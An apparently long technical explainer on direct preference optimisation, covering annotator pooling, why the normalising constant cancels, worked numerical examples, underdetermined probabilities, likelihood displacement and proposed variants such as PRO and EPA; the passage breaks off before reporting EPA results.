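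### Pooling two annotators

So far the model could fit the choices perfectly, but it usually can't when the data mixes annotators with different tastes. Dumoulin and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated coffee drinkers, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes it hot. For each comparison, the researchers pick the iced-coffee drinker with probability 2/5 and the hot-coffee drinker with probability 3/5, without recording which one answered. The drinkers' implicit distributions are the two peaks from the earlier one-dimensional test, at −2.5 (iced) and 2.5 (hot).

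If a single person had both tastes, with a p* containing both peaks, lukewarm coffee (at 0) would lose nearly every comparison with either favourite. With two people, the results are very different:

| Comparison | One annotator with both tastes | Two annotators, one taste each |
|---|---|---|
| Iced beats hot | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Lukewarm beats iced | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Lukewarm beats hot | 0.04 | 0.43 |

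The person who likes hot coffee and the person who likes iced coffee both prefer lukewarm to the other's favourite. Lukewarm coffee is therefore a common second choice and does well in pairwise comparisons. When the researchers fitted a single density with Luce's rule, it missed the regions that either drinker liked and put its probability in between, on lukewarm coffee that neither wants.

The log-odds of hot over iced, iced over lukewarm and lukewarm over hot are 0.41, −0.41 and −0.30. They sum to −0.30 rather than zero, so the data shows that no single density fits under Luce's rule or any other rule in the family. In the two-response example of Xu and colleagues, pooling people with different tastes could not cause this misfit, because some pair of probabilities always fits a single win rate. The misfit requires at least three outcomes, including one that can serve as a compromise.

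The researchers found the same effect in text. They drew 32,768 pairs of texts from the "whole" model and labelled them in two ways. For the first dataset, either the "short" or the "long" model, picked at random for each pair, chose between the texts. For the second, a single simulated annotator chose, with an equal mixture of the two models' distributions as its p*. They used the length-normalised rule for both the choices and the training. Starting from the "whole" model, they trained one model on each dataset. The model trained on the second dataset correctly learned to write both short and long sentences. The model trained on the first wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either the "short" or the "long" model did.

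In the coffee example, the researchers repaired the damage by fitting a mixture of two densities, one for each annotator, and assuming that each choice came from one of the two. This recovered both drinkers' distributions even though the data didn't record who had answered. But the method requires knowing the number of groups in advance, and it failed when they tried it on the language models. They suggest recording each annotator's identity, or traits that predict their taste, such as age or location, and giving this information to the model along with the prompt.

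## How DPO makes the normalising constant cancel

If a developer uses log π as the reward, training moves the language model towards p*, and nothing in the loss keeps it near the reference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) builds the reference model into the reward. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the KL-penalised objective of RLHF, whose exact solution contains a normalising constant, Z(x), that is infeasible to compute for text. Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when DPO takes the difference between their rewards, as any shift common to both rewards would.

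### Solving for the reward

The best language model for a reward r and a penalty strength β is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

In RLHF, the developer has r and wants π. Rafailov and colleagues used the equation in the other direction, to find a reward for which a given π would be best. Taking logarithms, multiplying by β and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

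The first term is the implicit reward, written r̂(x, y) below. It needs only the log-probabilities that the two language models give to the response, which are quick to compute. The second term contains the infeasible sum over all responses, but it has the same value for every response to the prompt. It is a shift, so it drops out of the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) = σ(r̂(x, A) − r̂(x, B)).

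The second term also cancels from the Plackett–Luce formula, so DPO can learn from rankings as well as pairs.

The normalising constant cancels only when both responses answer the same prompt. If an annotator compared a response to x₁ with a response to x₂, the difference in reward would still contain β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂).

### The loss and its gradient

DPO trains the language model on the usual comparison loss, with the implicit reward in place of a reward model's output:

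loss = −log σ(r̂(x, chosen) − r̂(x, rejected)).

If r̂ predicts every choice correctly, it equals the annotators' reward up to a constant for each prompt, and π is the KL-penalised optimum for that reward. The developer gets this result without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model. The KL penalty is no longer a separate term and, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, enters only through the reference model's probabilities.

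Training usually starts with π equal to π_ref. Every implicit reward is then zero, the model predicts one half for every pair, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Each training step moves the parameters in the direction

β · σ(r̂(x, rejected) − r̂(x, chosen)) · (∇ log π(chosen | x) − ∇ log π(rejected | x)).

The difference in brackets raises the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. The σ factor, which sets the size of the step, starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.05 once the chosen response leads by 3, so pairs the model already orders correctly have little further effect on training. The reference model affects the update only through this factor, because its probabilities stay fixed during training.

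Rafailov and colleagues also tried a method without the factor, which just raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones. This method has no limit on how far it lowers the log-probability of a rejected response. When summarising forum posts, the resulting model wrote the same word over and over.

### One reward from each class

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. This sorts all rewards into classes, each made up of one reward and its shifted versions. They prove two lemmas, corresponding to results above, which show that equivalent rewards give the same choice probabilities and have the same KL-penalised optimum. A developer who wants that optimum can therefore use any reward from the right class.

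It might seem that DPO can learn fewer rewards than an ordinary reward model, because the probabilities in π must total one. Their main theorem shows that it loses nothing that matters. If β is positive and π_ref gives every response a positive probability, every class contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref). To find it, take any reward r in the class and subtract β log Z(x). By the rearranged equation, what remains is β log(π/π_ref), where π is the optimum for r. (If there are infinitely many possible responses, Z(x) must also be finite, as it is when rewards have an upper limit.)

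Each class contains only one such reward, because adding a nonzero constant to it would multiply every probability in π by the same factor, and the probabilities would no longer sum to one.

The reward that DPO picks from each class is the one that satisfies

Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β) = 1,

where the sum runs over all responses. In words, exp(r̂/β) averages to one over responses drawn from the reference model. Each term in the sum is simply π(y | x), so the language model's softmaxes enforce the condition automatically.

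### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β is 1.

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimum | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 3.695 | 0.784 | 0.45 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.815 | 0.173 | −0.55 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.042 | −1.55 |
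| Total | | 1 | 4.710 | 1 | |

Z(x) is 4.710 and its logarithm is 1.55, so each implicit reward is the original reward minus 1.55. The exponentials of the implicit rewards are 1.569, 0.577 and 0.212, and their average, weighted by the reference probabilities, is one.

Adding 10 to every reward raises Z(x) to about 103,700 and log Z(x) to 11.55. The implicit reward of A is still 0.45 (12 − 11.55), and the other implicit rewards and all the probabilities are also unchanged. Three mediocre responses therefore get the same implicit rewards as three superb ones if the reward gaps within each set are the same.

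An implicit reward of zero means that training did not change a response's probability. B has a negative implicit reward, even though it is better than C, because training moved some of B's probability to A. If training changes any of the probabilities for a prompt, some responses have positive implicit rewards and others have negative ones, however good or bad the responses are as a group.

The level of the implicit rewards also depends on the reference model's probabilities. If the reference model gave A a probability of 0.98 and each of the others 0.01, the implicit reward of A would be 0.015 instead of 0.45, with the same original rewards. No probability can exceed one, so an implicit reward cannot exceed β log(1/π_ref(y | x)), which for A is 0.02 with the new reference model. This limit is low for short answers such as "yes" and very high for long texts, because their reference probabilities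 are tiny.

A developer who ranked responses to different prompts by implicit reward would thus favour those whose probability had grown most, which may not be the best. The *Poolwise* experiments measured the same selection problem with ordinary reward models. Normalisation determines which constant DPO uses, but that constant carries no information about quality.

### The best attainable value for a prompt

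The term that cancels, β log Z(x), has a meaning of its own. For any language model π, the KL-penalised objective for prompt x equals

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*),

where π* here is the optimum. This follows from the derivation of the exact solution, multiplied through by −β. The KL term is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*, so β log Z(x) is the highest value that the objective can reach for that prompt.

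In the example, this value is 1.55. The optimum earns an average reward of 1.74 and pays a penalty of 0.19. Staying at the reference model costs nothing but earns only 1.3. Always writing A earns 2, but the penalty is log(1/0.5), or 0.69, which leaves 1.31. Changing β changes both the best model and its value:

| β | Probabilities of A, B and C | β log Z(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.000, 0.000, 0.000 | 1.93 |
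| 0.5 | 0.919, 0.075, 0.007 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 0.784, 0.173, 0.042 | 1.55 |
| 4 | 0.585, 0.273, 0.142 | 1.37 |
| 16 | 0.522, 0.294, 0.184 | 1.32 |

β log Z(x) approaches 2, the highest available reward, as β falls towards zero, and 1.3, the reference model's average reward, as β grows. Rafailov and colleagues interpret β log Z(x) as the soft value function of the reference model. In reinforcement learning, a value is the reward an agent can expect from a given starting point, and "soft" refers to this smooth transition between the average and the maximum.

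The quantity β log Z(x) is also the ideal baseline for reinforcement learning near the optimum. At the optimum, the reward minus the penalty, r − β log(π/π_ref), is the same for every response. It is 2 − 0.45 for A, 1 + 0.55 for B and 0 + 1.55 for C, all of which equal 1.55. Subtracting β log Z(x) leaves zero for every sample, so individual samples no longer push the model in random directions.

Computing this baseline exactly would require the infeasible sum. Rafailov and colleagues say that the second network PPO uses to estimate it can be difficult to train, and that some researchers instead subtract the reward of one human-written response as a rough substitute. They suggest that the difficulty of estimating the baseline, which DPO does not need, is one source of PPO's instability.

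Their experiments are consistent with this. In one task, a language model continued film reviews in a positive tone, and an existing sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence from the reference model, even when PPO used the classifier's scores. In the summarisation task, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. However, the two methods differ in many ways besides the baseline, so these comparisons don't show how much of DPO's advantage comes from the constant.

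### What distribution DPO learns

Rafailov and colleagues treat the annotators' preferences as coming from a reward, and the trained model as the best compromise between that reward and the KL penalty. If the annotators' choices instead reflect a distribution p*, the trained model's relation to p* depends on the choice rule, and Dumoulin and colleagues work out two cases.

Suppose annotators judge improvement over the reference model, so that

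P(A beats B) = σ(β log(p*(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(p*(B)/π_ref(B))).

DPO then predicts preferences with the same rule, using π in place of p*. This rule belongs to the family in the previous section, with f = β and g = −β log π_ref, so a perfect fit gives π = p*. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest that annotators might choose this way if they discount the fluency all the responses share.

Now suppose that annotators follow Luce's rule. A perfectly fitted reward is log p* plus a constant, and here the fitted reward is the implicit one:

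β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = log p*(y) + C.

Dividing by β and exponentiating shows that π is proportional to π_ref · p*^(1/β). This rescaled product is called a product of experts, and a response needs a reasonable probability under both distributions to have a high probability under π.

The data can't show whether annotators judge improvement or follow Luce's rule, because the choices, the loss and the trained model are the same either way. In the worked example, A beats B 73.1% of the time, B beats C equally often, and DPO learns probabilities of 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042. If annotators judge improvement, those probabilities are p*. If they follow Luce's rule, p* is (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), and the trained model is proportional to the product of p* and the reference model.

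Luce's rule seems the more natural assumption for annotators who see only two texts, because the improvement rule contains π_ref, whose probabilities they don't know, and β, which the developer chooses. Training on the same choices with a β of 0.5 would give (0.919, 0.075, 0.007), which differs from (0.784, 0.173, 0.042), so at most one of them can be the annotators' p*. DPO therefore recovers p* under the improvement rule only if the developer's β matches the one in the annotators' rule.

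Dumoulin and colleagues checked both results on their one-dimensional test. The reference model was a broad bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 5, and p* had its usual peaks at −2.5 and 2.5. DPO recovered p* when the annotator judged improvement. When the annotator followed Luce's rule, the learned density closely matched the product formula for β = 1, 4 and 16. In that formula, the density at 0, between the peaks, is 5% of the density at 2.5 when β is 1, 52% when β is 4 and 93% when β is 16. At β = 16, the result looks much like the reference model.

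In practice β is usually less than one. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default, which raises p* to the tenth power under Luce's rule. In the worked example, the model would then write A more than 99.99% of the time, although annotators choose B over A in more than a quarter of comparisons.

### When the reference model is already right

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, object to this behaviour. They assume that the ideal language model is p*, whose probabilities reproduce the annotators' choices under Luce's rule. If the reference model already equals p* on some prompts but is poor on others, training should leave it unchanged on the first group and improve it on the second. They prove that DPO, and a broad family of losses that depend on π only through its ratio to π_ref, can't always do both.

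In an example with two prompts, annotators pick response A over response B two times in three on each. With β = 1, DPO fits these choices by doubling the odds of A relative to the reference model on both prompts. On the first prompt, the reference model gives A a probability of 1/3, and DPO improves this to 1/2. On the second, the reference model already gives A the ideal probability of 2/3, so DPO makes it worse by raising it to 4/5. A larger β would reduce both the improvement and the damage. The best change is the same for both prompts because the loss depends only on the change from the reference model and the win rate, and the win rates are equal.

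Hu and colleagues also show that adjusting the penalty strength β doesn't generally lead to p*. DPO's solution approaches the reference model as β grows, and as β shrinks it approaches a model that always writes the most probable response under p*. They confirmed this in a test with three responses whose ideal probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With β set to 0.00001, DPO put practically all of the probability on the first response.

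These results are correct, but they count against DPO only if p* is the right target. RLHF with a KL penalty has the same exact solution, so it also moves the good prompt to 4/5. A developer who wants higher rewards at a limited distance from the reference model would consider that an improvement, since A is the better response, but one who wants the range of outputs to match people's preferences would not. The example of one excellent response among 10,000 poor ones showed that p* can itself be a bad policy.

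For someone who does want p*, Hu and colleagues propose new losses. One of them uses log π as the reward, as Xu and colleagues did, and adds a separate penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π). When the reference model already equals p*, the comparison term and the penalty are both minimised at p*, so training doesn't change the model. In the three-response test, training with this loss converged to the ideal probabilities. Hu and colleagues also trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on a dataset of dialogues and one of film reviews, and report higher win rates than DPO. GPT-4 was the judge for the dialogues.

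In 2023, Dumoulin and colleagues derived a weighted geometric average, π_ref^(1−α) · p*^α, that has the same two properties. If π_ref equals p*, the result is p*, because the exponents add up to one. As α increases from 0 to 1, the result moves from the reference model to p*. In the two-prompt example with α = 0.5, the poor prompt improves from 1/3 to 1/2, as with DPO, while the good prompt stays at 2/3. The loss for this average is outside the family that Hu and colleagues criticise, because it contains an extra term in log π_ref.

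A more practical objection concerns datasets in which each prompt has one pair of responses and one label. The preferred response then has an observed win rate of 100%, and training can push the loss towards zero by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, whatever π_ref and β are. Hu and colleagues conclude that the exact minimisers need not depend on the reference model. An unrestricted reward model has a similar problem with such data. In practice, training stops early and shares parameters between prompts, which keeps the model closer to the reference than the exact minimisers need be.

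### Correcting a reward for length

Shifting the reward does not change the KL-penalised optimum, but a developer may edit the reward before optimising it, and the edit can depend on the shift. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) studies edits that remove a bias, such as a preference for long responses.

A standard way to remove a bias is to estimate how strongly the reward depends on a feature and subtract that part. Lamparth and colleagues define this dependence, which they call linear reliance, as the coefficients of the best linear approximation of the reward by the chosen features. For a single feature, the coefficient is

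g = average of (feature × reward) / average of (feature²).

The formula has no constant term to absorb a shift. Suppose A, B and C are 300, 200 and 100 tokens long and equally common in the data used for the estimate. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, each extra 100 tokens goes with exactly one more unit of reward, so a sensible estimate would be 1. The formula gives different answers for different levels:

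| Rewards of A, B and C | Coefficient g per 100 tokens | Rewards after subtracting g × length |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.57 | 0.29, −0.14, −0.57 |
| 12, 11, 10 | 4.86 | −2.57, 1.29, 5.14 |
| 0.45, −0.55, −1.55 | −0.09 | 0.73, −0.36, −1.46 |

Before the correction, all three sets of rewards predict the same choices and have the same optimum. Afterwards, the first set still favours long responses, though less than before. The second strongly favours short ones. The third, the implicit rewards from the worked example, favours long responses slightly more than before. No later normalisation can undo the correction's changes to the gaps between responses.

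Lamparth and colleagues give a centred version of the measure that doesn't depend on the shift. In this example, subtracting the prompt's mean reward and mean length before computing g gives a coefficient of 1 for all three sets. With many prompts, each needs its own means, because each has its own constant. Implicit rewards also need centring, because their level depends on β and on the reference model. With β = 0.1, for example, the same choices would give implicit rewards of 0.07, −0.93 and −1.93, and the uncentred coefficient would change again, to −0.26.

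## What stays undetermined when some responses are never compared

The proof that a normalised model recovers p* assumes that the comparisons cover every response, but real datasets cover only a tiny fraction. Most have one pair of responses per prompt, out of perhaps 10^470 that a language model could write. Each response outside that pair adds an unknown, and requiring the probabilities to sum to one removes only one unknown in total.

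### Counting the constants

We can draw the responses to a prompt as points and link two points if annotators have compared them. Responses linked directly or through a chain form a connected group, and a response that nobody has compared with another is a group by itself. We assume for now that we know the exact win rate of every compared pair, and that each rate is strictly between 0 and 1.

Within a group of responses linked by comparisons, the win rates determine every difference in reward, because the log-odds along a chain of comparisons add up to the difference between its two ends. The win rates don't determine differences between groups, because no comparison pairs responses from different groups, and adding a constant to every reward in one group leaves the differences within it unchanged. A reward over K groups therefore has K unknown constants, one for each group.

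A normalised model has K − 1. Take any reward that fits the choices, let W₁, …, W_K be the total weights of the groups, and add a constant c₁, …, c_K to the rewards in each. The exponentials of the new rewards are probabilities only if

e^(c₁) · W₁ + … + e^(c_K) · W_K = 1.

We can choose K − 1 of the constants freely, as long as their terms total less than one, and the equation fixes the last. So the comparisons determine how each group's probability is split among its members, but not how much each group gets. If K is 1, the only group gets all the probability, which is the earlier result for full coverage. Each new comparison that joins two groups removes one unknown.

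Even within a group, a preference inferred from a chain of comparisons can be unreliable, because small errors in a probability near 0 or 1 are large errors in the log-odds. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example in which A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 2% of the time. Multiplying the odds along the chain implies that A beats C 67% of the time. But if a model learns 99.99% for A against B, it will predict 99.5% for A against C, and if it learns 98.01%, it will predict 50.1%.

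### One compared pair among four responses

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses (A, B, C and D), the reference model gives each a probability of 0.25, and β is 1. Annotators have compared only A and B, and A wins 75% of the time. The groups are {A, B}, {C} and {D}, so a reward has three unknown constants and a normalised model has two.

DPO fits the choices perfectly whenever A is three times as probable as B, that is, when π(A) = 3t and π(B) = t for some t below 0.25. C and D can share the rest in any way. Some of the perfect fits are:

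| π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | π(D) | Implicit reward of A | Implicit reward of B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7425 | 0.2475 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1.09 | −0.01 | 0.562 |
| 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.41 | −0.69 | 0.562 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.48 | −2.12 | −3.22 | 0.562 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.01 | −2.12 | −3.22 | 0.562 |

The first model writes A or B 99% of the time and the last two do so 4% of the time, yet the loss is the same. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains this by distinguishing two normalisations. The language model's probabilities sum to one over all responses, while the choice probabilities in the loss sum to one over the two responses in the pair.

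Each row is the KL-penalised optimum for some set of true rewards. The first is optimal if C and D have rewards 3.9 below B's, and the third if their rewards are 3.9 above B's. Someone who read C and D could easily tell these cases apart, but no number of further comparisons between A and B would distinguish them.

### Finite data and Ford's condition

With a limited number of labels, even a connected group may not have a finite best fit. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, restate a condition that Ford proved in 1957. A finite maximum-likelihood fit exists exactly when, for every split of the items into two sets, each set has won at least one comparison against the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other.

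Butler and Whelan also work out the fitted probability for each pair when the condition fails. It lies strictly between 0 and 1 if chains of wins run both ways between the two items, and it is 0 or 1 if they run one way only. If no chain runs in either direction, any probability fits equally well. Suppose A has beaten B once and C once. All three are in one connected group, but no chain of wins links B and C, so the data don't determine which of them is better.

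A typical preference dataset has one pair and one label for each prompt. The chosen response has won every comparison, which violates Ford's condition, so the loss keeps falling no matter how large the gap in implicit reward gets.

*Aligning Transformers with Continuous Feedback via Energy Rank Alignment* (2024) concludes that the optimal DPO model then gives the chosen response a probability of 1 and the rejected one a probability of 0. Minimising the loss requires only that the rejected response's probability be 0. In the four-response example, a model with π(A) = 0.01 and π(B) = 10^−10 has a gap of 18.4 and a loss of 10^−8, although it writes C or D 99% of the time.

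Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO, trains the model towards a fixed gap instead of an ever larger one. It leaves the pair's total probability as unconstrained as DPO does, because its loss also depends only on the gap.

Datasets with more responses per prompt don't necessarily help. UltraFeedback, which is widely used, has four graded responses for each of about 64,000 instructions, but developers often keep only the best response and one other. For each prompt, the loss then determines only that one response should be much more probable than the other, relative to the reference model.

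### When both probabilities fall

This freedom shows up in training. Several groups reported in 2024 that DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, since the lost probability must go to other responses. They call it benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one and catastrophic if they are much worse.

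Each run trained a model on a single prompt with one-token responses, to rule out complicated causes. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The table shows the chosen token's probability at the start of training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Start | Lowest | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
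| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 | 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The displacement was mostly harmless when the two tokens had opposite meanings, but when their meanings were similar, much of the probability could go to tokens that meant the opposite. For example, a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" became more likely to answer "Yes". The chosen token's probability also fell with IPO and in models that had skipped the usual round of training on the chosen answers.

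### What gradient descent selects

The loss permits both probabilities to fall but doesn't require it. Suppose that each response in the four-response example had its own logit, which training could change independently. The gradient of log π(A) − log π(B) is then 1 for A's logit, −1 for B's and 0 for the other two. Starting from the reference model, gradient descent would raise A's logit by 0.549, lower B's by the same amount and stop at the perfect fit with probabilities of 0.402, 0.134, 0.232 and 0.232. A's probability would rise throughout. If A won every comparison, training would never stop and A's probability would approach 1, so the *Energy Rank Alignment* claim is right about gradient descent in this idealised case.

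In a real network, responses share parameters. The logit of a token is the dot product of the hidden representation and a vector specific to that token. DPO moves the hidden representation in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This raises the logit of any token whose vector points in that direction, whether or not the token appears in the data.

A simplified case with one number per token shows how "Yes" can gain. Let the numbers be −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and 1 for "Yes", and let the initial probabilities be 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. The chosen token's number minus the rejected token's is −1 − (−2) = 1, so training increases the hidden value. If it increases by 2, each logit changes by twice its token's number (−2, −4 and 2), and the new probabilities are 0.24, 0.004 and 0.76. The ratio of the probability of "No" to that of "Never" has risen, and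 the DPO loss with β = 1 has dropped from 0.693 to 0.127, but the model mostly answers "Yes". This happens because the subtraction cancels what "No" and "Never" have in common, which here is that both mean no.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score, called CHES, from the hidden representations of the two responses. H⁺ is the sum of these representations over the chosen response's tokens, and H⁻ is the sum over the rejected response's tokens. CHES is the inner product of H⁺ and H⁻ minus the squared length of H⁺. Their theory assumes that training can adjust each hidden representation freely and that training steps are very small, so they tested the score on real networks. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between sets. The chosen responses' probability fell more in sets with higher scores and rose in those with the lowest scores.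 The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the fall.

Displacement can make models refuse far fewer unsafe prompts after safety training. The researchers had two chat models write pairs of responses to unsafe prompts, then trained each model with DPO to prefer refusals. Both models already refused most of the time, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. Adding a loss term that directly raises the chosen response's probability also prevented it, but filtering produced higher refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well,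 but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

DPO has improved many models on general benchmarks, and Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in those settings. When displacement is harmful, DPO training doesn't reveal it because, as Dai and Du point out, the method learns without sampling from the model. Reinforcement learning samples from the model, so a reward model that scored the responses correctly could penalise those that gained probability.

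Shared parameters are also useful, because without them training on one pair would teach a model nothing about other responses. But they may make a perfect fit impossible. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes DPO in this case as a projection of the true reward onto the rewards the network can express.

### Keeping the KL penalty

One remedy, used in *Beyond RLHF*, is to add a separate penalty on KL(π ‖ π_ref) back to the comparison loss. In the four-response example, a very small penalty selects the perfect fit closest to the reference model. This fit has probabilities of 0.350, 0.117, 0.266 and 0.266. A larger penalty also pulls the probabilities of A and B closer together. Estimating the penalty directly requires generating text during training, which DPO was designed to avoid.

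### A regulariser over all responses

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, attribute this problem, which they call likelihood underdetermination, to the loss. Before preference training, both responses in a pair are far more probable than meaningless text. The paper argues that forgetting during training tends to lower both probabilities, and that once the gap between them is large, the DPO gradient is too small to raise them again.

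Their cure starts from a way of splitting the DPO loss in two. Let p be the rate at which A beats B, and let z be r̂(A) − r̂(B), the difference in implicit reward. Since log σ(z) − log σ(−z) = z, the average loss for the pair is

−p log σ(z) − (1 − p) log σ(−z) = −(p − ½)z + KL(½ ‖ σ(z)) + log 2,

where the KL term is the divergence of a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability σ(z). The term (p − ½)z contains everything that the annotators' choices contribute. The KL term is a regulariser: it doesn't depend on the choices, and it pulls z towards zero.

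If the regulariser covered every pair of responses, it would be zero only when all the implicit rewards were equal, which means π = π_ref because probabilities sum to one. Ordinary DPO computes the regulariser only on the labelled pairs, where it depends on the same differences as the rest of the loss. But the regulariser needs no labels, so Guo and colleagues extend it to all responses. They prove that at the optimum, if one exists, the ratio π/π_ref has the same value C for every unlabelled response. The ratio is above C for labelled responses that win more than they lose and below C for those that lose more.

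Summing over all pairs of texts is infeasible, so they treat all the unlabelled responses as a single "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, which takes almost no extra computation. They prove that this shortcut doesn't change the optimal probability of any labelled response or the total probability of the unlabelled ones.

For paired data, one version of proximalized preference optimization (PRO) amounts to DPO with invented comparisons added. Each labelled response is also compared with the hyper response and wins half the time. Chains of wins then run in both directions between all the items, so Ford's condition holds and the fit is finite and unique.

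In the four-response example, C and D form the hyper response. A setting η controls how much weight goes to the labelled responses, and the results are as follows:

| A's observed win rate | η | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) + π(D) | Predicted win rate of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.317 | 0.191 | 0.492 | 62.4% |
| 75% | 0.9 | 0.382 | 0.146 | 0.472 | 72.4% |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.396 | 0.138 | 0.467 | 74.2% |

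The pair's total probability is now determined, and a single label no longer drives the gap to infinity, but the model underestimates how often A wins by an amount that depends on η. The extra information is an assumption rather than evidence about C and D, so the method keeps their total probability close to the reference model's even if both are much better than A.

With long texts, the labelled responses are so improbable that the hyper response has a probability of almost exactly one before and after training. Its implicit reward is therefore about zero, which gives the labelled responses a fixed reference point. With one label, η = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the chosen response's probability by about 200 and divides the rejected one's by the same factor. The method doesn't control how probability moves among the unlabelled responses. Guo and colleagues consider this a minor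 problem, because nearly all unlabelled responses start with extremely low probabilities and their total probability is fixed. But that total is nearly one, so probability could still move from good unlabelled responses to bad ones.

The proofs assume that π can be any distribution and that the regulariser's weight, α, is large enough for an optimum to exist. In the experiments, PRO raised the probability of the chosen responses. The researchers trained Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, on about 170,000 pairs from a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. DPO's responses became much longer during training and its win rate fell, while PRO's length and win rate held steady. But length is an imperfect sign of underdetermination, because responses also grew from 114 to 236 in length under Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad labels and doesn't depend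 only on differences within pairs.

A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback scored 6.06 with the paired version of PRO and 5.52 with DPO on MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers from 1 to 10. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, it scored 29.0 with PRO and 19.2 with DPO. DPO did slightly better on ARC, a set of science questions, and on AlpacaEval 2.0 without correction for length. Each figure is the best over several values of β, and the researchers ran all these tests themselves.

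The choice of α can matter a great deal. In one test, Guo and colleagues gave PRO separate good and bad labels and discarded 99% of the good responses. With α at 2.5, the trained model produced meaningless repetition and won only 5.6% of its comparisons. Raising α to 17.5 increased the win rate to 57.2%, higher than with the full dataset.

### A model of the best response

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, also start from the fact that the DPO loss can have several minimisers, only one of which is the KL-penalised optimum. They prove that if even one response never appears in the data, the loss has no unique minimiser. This agrees with the count above, since that response adds a group and so another free constant.

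They replace the Bradley–Terry model with one for the probability that a response is preferred to every other possible response:

p(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y′)),

where the sum runs over all responses y′. This is Luce's rule with every response on offer. Fitting it by maximum likelihood, with the implicit reward in place of r, has exactly one solution, and that solution is the KL-penalised optimum. The proof follows the earlier one for full coverage: at a perfect fit the rewards differ only by a constant, which normalisation fixes. The theorem assumes that people would prefer only a finite set of responses, all with finite rewards, and that every other response has a reward of minus infinity.

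The guarantee also assumes much richer data than DPO has. Choosing the best response from the full set compares the winner with every other response, so knowing the probabilities of these choices puts all the responses people might prefer in one connected group. When comparisons connect every response, the Bradley–Terry model also has a unique fit up to an additive constant. The theoretical advantage therefore comes at least as much from the assumed data as from the new model.

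No dataset contains choices from all possible texts, and the sum is infeasible, so the researchers use an approximation called Energy Preference Alignment (EPA). Its loss for one prompt is

−log [exp(r̂(x, chosen)) / Σ exp(r̂(x, y))],

where the sum covers the chosen response, the rejected response and a few responses written for other prompts in the same batch. Without the responses to other prompts, this is the DPO loss. The added responses cost nothing to label, because an answer to a different question is almost certainly worse. The researchers found that DPO fails to learn this: after training, its implicit rewards for such mismatched responses were not much lower than for the rejected ones.

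EPA links the labelled pair to some off-topic text, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to it. The chosen response wins every comparison, so Ford's condition still fails and the reward gaps can grow without limit. Lowering the implicit rewards of all the responses in the sum by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the chosen response's probability can still fall. A separate theorem shows that the approximation error vanishes as the number of samples grows, but it requires the losing responses to be generated in a particular way, and EPA uses mismatched responses as a practical substitute.

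The 2024 preprint reports tests on UltraFeedback with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model:

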